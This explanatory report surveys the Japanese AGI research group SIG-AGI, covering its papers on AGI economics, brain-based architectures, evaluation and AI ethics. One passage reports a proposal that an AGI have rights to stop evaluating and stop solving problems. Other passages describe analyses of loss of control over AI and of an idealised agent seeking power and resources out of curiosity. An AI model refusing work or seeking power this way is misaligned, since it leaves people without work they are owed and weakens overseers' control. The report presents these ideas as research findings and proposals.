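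A few regulars wrote or co-wrote most of the 14 papers. Yoshinori Okamoto, who works at a law and patent office, wrote five, Yamakawa wrote or co-wrote four, and Tomohiro Inoue, who writes on the economics of AGI, wrote two.

Language models first appeared in the group's papers in February 2020, when Rzepka and two colleagues used BERT, a model that fills in missing words, to add goals, merits and drawbacks to a store of simple concepts. By December 2024, three of the seven papers were about language models. In one of them, Daiki Shirafuji and colleagues trained a model further on biased text. They subtracted its original weights (the numbers it had learned) from the new ones to get a "bias vector", then subtracted that vector from the original model. Bias scores improved on average across three models, and performance on ordinary language tasks did not fall.

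### Jobs and public involvement in 2015

In *Artificial General Intelligence and Social Design*, Sakurai (2015) expected AGI to start a race between people and machines that the machines would inevitably win, and people would lose jobs as a result. Sakurai wanted AGI researchers and social scientists to redesign society together to reduce the danger. The argument for such a large change depends heavily on the machines being certain to win.

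Inoue (2015), in *The Second Great Divergence*, described an economic mechanism for the same outcome. In standard growth models, each added machine increases output by less than the last because the number of workers is limited. If AGI can replace any worker, machines can also supply the labour, and that limit disappears. Output is then Y = AK, where K is the capital stock and A is output per unit of capital. Inoue concluded that growth would speed up over time while the employment rate and labour's share of income both approached zero. Because nearly all income would go to owners of capital, he proposed a basic income for people who own none.

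Inoue's result depends on AGI being a perfect substitute for human labour. If some essential tasks still require people, wages for those tasks might not fall, and labour's share of income need not vanish. Ten years later, in December 2025, Inoue focused more on differences between countries, arguing that a country relying on imported AGI could stagnate or decline and that Japan therefore needed its own.

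In *Artificial General Intelligence*, Arisa Ema (2015) thought AGI might change what people value and how they live, and wanted many kinds of people involved in the research "from upstream", while its direction was still open. Ema also recommended managing risks, and talking to the public about them, before any crisis. These proposals did not depend on AGI taking many jobs.

### Prior knowledge and the brain-based programme

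Yamakawa's paper at the first meeting was about how much a general system must know before it starts to learn. In the abstract published by the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence, he argued that AGI needs "generic prior knowledge" as well as data. Prior knowledge is the set of assumptions a learner brings to what it observes, and it is generic if those assumptions hold across many tasks. Yamakawa looked for such assumptions in information theory and in the constraints of the physical world. An everyday example would be that an object still exists when it is out of sight.

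This is a more practical starting point than AIXI's. AIXI, the ideal agent in the 2014 survey, has to allow for every environment a computer could simulate, but a machine that will only operate in the physical world can rule out most of those in advance.

Ichisugi held a similar view. In slides for SIG-AGI's 18th meeting, in August 2021, he wrote that computing power alone could not give an AGI the knowledge it needs. Designers would have to build some of it in, and others would have to teach it the rest. In his view, the first AGI people need is one that can do a job about as well as a person after being taught how, and it would not have to solve problems that humans cannot.

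Ichisugi's accompanying paper, *Research plan of brain-based AGI architecture based on the reward maximization principle*, names three core techniques: recursive reinforcement learning, program synthesis and generative models. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from rewards by trial and error. Ichisugi's group had presented its own version, RGoal, at SIG-AGI in 2018 as a model of the front part of the brain's cortex. RGoal divides a task into subroutines that can call themselves or one another to any depth.

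Ichisugi gave the example of putting up a ladder, which is part of both changing a light bulb and cutting a branch. An agent that has learned to do this once can use it for both jobs, and can ignore everything that isn't nearby while doing it. Each step carries a small penalty and reaching the subgoal carries none, so the agent gets the most reward by taking the fewest steps, and nobody has to design a separate reward for every subroutine.

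In program synthesis, the agent builds its own programs, which in this design are collections of rules for what to do in a given state. The generative model connects the agent's working memory to the state of the world and lets the agent infer things it cannot see.

Experiments in the real world are expensive and noisy, so Ichisugi proposed a much simpler world modelled on "roguelike" computer games, in which time moves in steps and objects sit on a grid. In one task, the agent has to knock a stone against a shell to get a nut, then eat the nut. The first prototype tracked exact positions and needed dozens of rules for turning and approaching. A version from November 2020 ignored exact distances, and its program had six rules.

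Ichisugi had written the first program by hand to see what an agent would have to acquire from experience. The comparison is good evidence that a better representation shortens the program, but it does not establish that an agent can find the program on its own. Ichisugi was aiming for a demonstration in which an agent without the right tool would ask another how to make one.

The group's other papers address parts of the plan. In August 2019 the researchers reported that a slightly extended RGoal could prove theorems, and six months later they proposed a way to learn rules of inference based on how efficiently each leads to a correct answer. In March 2024 they changed the algorithm to make learning more stable when different tasks share subroutines, and confirmed that the change worked in several test tasks. In March 2026 Hidemoto Nakada of Juntendo University was due to present the team's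 work on Pro5Lang, a language designed for synthesised programs.

### Control, ethics and rights in the 2020s

By 2024 Yamakawa's papers for the group had moved from how to build AGI to how people might live with machines far more intelligent than themselves. That March he considered whether a superintelligence could come to care about all sentient beings, either because it had to survive within a society or because it explored values for itself. He acknowledged the philosopher Nick Bostrom's view that high intelligence can go with almost any goal, but still called this outcome realistic.

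A year later he gave the name "Benevolent Convergence Hypothesis" to a related idea, that advanced AI may arrive at benevolent values under certain conditions. He reasoned that if this were impossible, human efforts would be futile, so people should work on the assumption that it is possible. This is a reason to act as if the hypothesis were true, but it is not evidence for it. The reasoning also assumes that people could not control an AI with bad values.

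In December 2025, Yamakawa argued that attempts to control AI can make it harder to control. He estimated that the difficulty rises sharply at a capability ratio of 2.0 to 2.5, and his policy recommendations gave a weight of 50% to building relationships with AI and 30% to technical control. He called these numbers provisional; they came from three to five historical cases, too few to support such precise figures. He made stronger claims in the Japanese abstract, on JSAI's contents page *第31回汎用人工知能研究会* (2025), than in the English one, calling the loss of control structurally irreversible and putting the time left for effective action at about one or two years.

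In March 2025, Koichi Takahashi and Yusuke Hayashi presented a mathematical analysis of Self-AIXI, a variant of the ideal agent. They found that one term in its equations matches a quantity called variational empowerment. Empowerment measures how much knowing an agent's actions helps predict what it will sense next, so an agent with many effective options scores highly. They concluded that curiosity alone could lead to power-seeking, whereas AI safety researchers usually expect an AI to seek power as a means to some other goal. An AI devoted purely to science might still gather resources to run more experiments. Their result concerns an idealised agent and does not establish how far the same is true of systems people can build.

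Okamoto wanted to protect the machines as well as people. In August 2023 he proposed three basic rights for an AGI: to stay in a state where it does not distinguish subject from object, to stop evaluating, and to stop solving problems. His later papers covered a draft constitution for AI, legal personality and a scheme for certifying AGI systems. In two of them he proved theorems "under certain assumptions".

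### Invited talks and panels

After Goertzel's 2015 talk on bodies for AGI, several later guests spoke about risk and measurement. In February 2021 SIG-AGI invited Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute to speak on risk analysis, which commonly quantifies a risk as the probability of a harm multiplied by its severity. Baum wrote in his abstract that the method is useful even when nobody can readily quantify either, as is usual with a technology that does not yet exist. He thought AGI might pose a very severe risk but could also help with many other risks if people built it responsibly. He wanted risk analysis to inform both the design of AGI systems and public policy, much as Ema had wanted risk management to start early. The programme allowed half an hour afterwards for questions with Hiroshi Nakagawa and Satoshi Kurihara.

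The group had worried about measurement from early on. In March 2016, Miho Sakai, Arakawa and Yamakawa pointed out that testing task performance encourages developers to build in knowledge about each task, which produces a long list of special cases rather than general ability. They suggested judging a program by its length as well as its results, and tried the idea on Java sorting programs.

José Hernández-Orallo, of the Polytechnic University of Valencia, addressed the same problem that November in *Evaluating the capabilities and generality in artificial intelligence* (2021). He wanted evaluators to measure capabilities instead of scores on particular tasks. They would first identify what makes a problem hard, then profile how a system's performance changes as difficulty rises. An average score hides this information, because two systems can both get 70% when one fails only the hardest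 problems and the other fails easy and hard ones alike. He also wanted evaluators to study how much results vary between instances of the same task, and to assess AI that extends a person's abilities as well as AI that works separately.

The December 2024 session was about AI that does research. In *Towards AI That Conducts Research* (2024), Shiro Takagi distinguished between using AI for particular scientific tasks and having it carry out the research itself, as in "The AI Scientist", a project by the company Sakana AI. Takagi concentrated on automating machine learning research. Yamakawa then moderated a panel on AI scientists with Takagi, Rzepka and Yachima Kagurazaka, according to Rzepka's blog post *SIG-AGI-28 @ SIGAIs 2024* (Hokkaido University, 2024). Rzepka chaired the hybrid session alone and was also one of its speakers. In August 2025 the group held another panel, titled "The Need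 to Study Emergent Machine Ethics Now" (Yamakawa, Ichise and colleagues, *SIG-AGI 30th Panel Discussion*, 2025). Yamakawa uses "emergent machine ethics" to mean a successor to permanent human control.

Roy Siegelmann of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology was the invited speaker for March 2026. His abstract in the SIG-AGI programme describes a trade-off in aligning language models. People will refuse to use a model that ignores social norms, but one that follows them too closely may repeat popular falsehoods and reinforce echo chambers. In response, Siegelmann presented ways to train models to internalise norms of discourse and to compare systems with less reliance on hand-picked measures. He used "alignment" to mean fitting in with human norms, which is a narrower problem than Yamakawa's question of how to live with a superintelligence.

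### Contributors, review and the society's award

The meetings are open to people from outside universities. SIG-AGI's *sig agi 19* (2021), the programme for November 2021, lists five ordinary talks, none of them from a university. Speakers from NTT, the company Araya and a small private research company gave one each, and two speakers listed themselves as freelance. That was an extreme case. Across the programmes of February 2021, November 2021 and March 2026, seven of the 15 ordinary talks had speakers from universities, four from companies, three were by independent researchers and one came from Okamoto's law office.

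There is no sign that anyone referees the papers. J-STAGE classes them as "SIG papers" and technical reports, and the 2021 and 2026 programmes mention neither reviewers nor a selection process. Presenters also use the meetings to share work in progress. In February 2020 Satoshi Hikida presented experiments he had not finished in time for an earlier talk, and in March 2024 a team presented an incomplete attempt to teach a network the concept of number. Independent researcher Hideto Ishihara contributed a paper on "peace-oriented property" whose abstract is hard to connect with any established method.

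A paper's appearance in the series is therefore good evidence of what someone in the group was working on and when, but weak evidence that its claims are right. Some of the work later appeared elsewhere. Ichisugi's group presented RGoal at an international conference on neural networks in 2019, and a science-policy journal published Inoue's *The Second Great Divergence* (2017) as a special report with essentially the same abstract as the 2015 paper.

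Prizes are another, limited sign of quality. JSAI gives a yearly award for outstanding SIG papers, the 研究会優秀賞. For financial year 2025 it chose 24 papers from 521 presentations, including SIG-AGI's paper 32-05, from March 2026. The paper's title describes a generative model that produces language and action sequences simultaneously. Its four authors work at the Institute of Science Tokyo, and one of them, Kotaro Funakoshi, is a secretary of SIG-AGI. The awards went to 17 groups, with at most three each, so the paper probably competed mainly with others from SIG-AGI, which had 21 ordinary talks that year.
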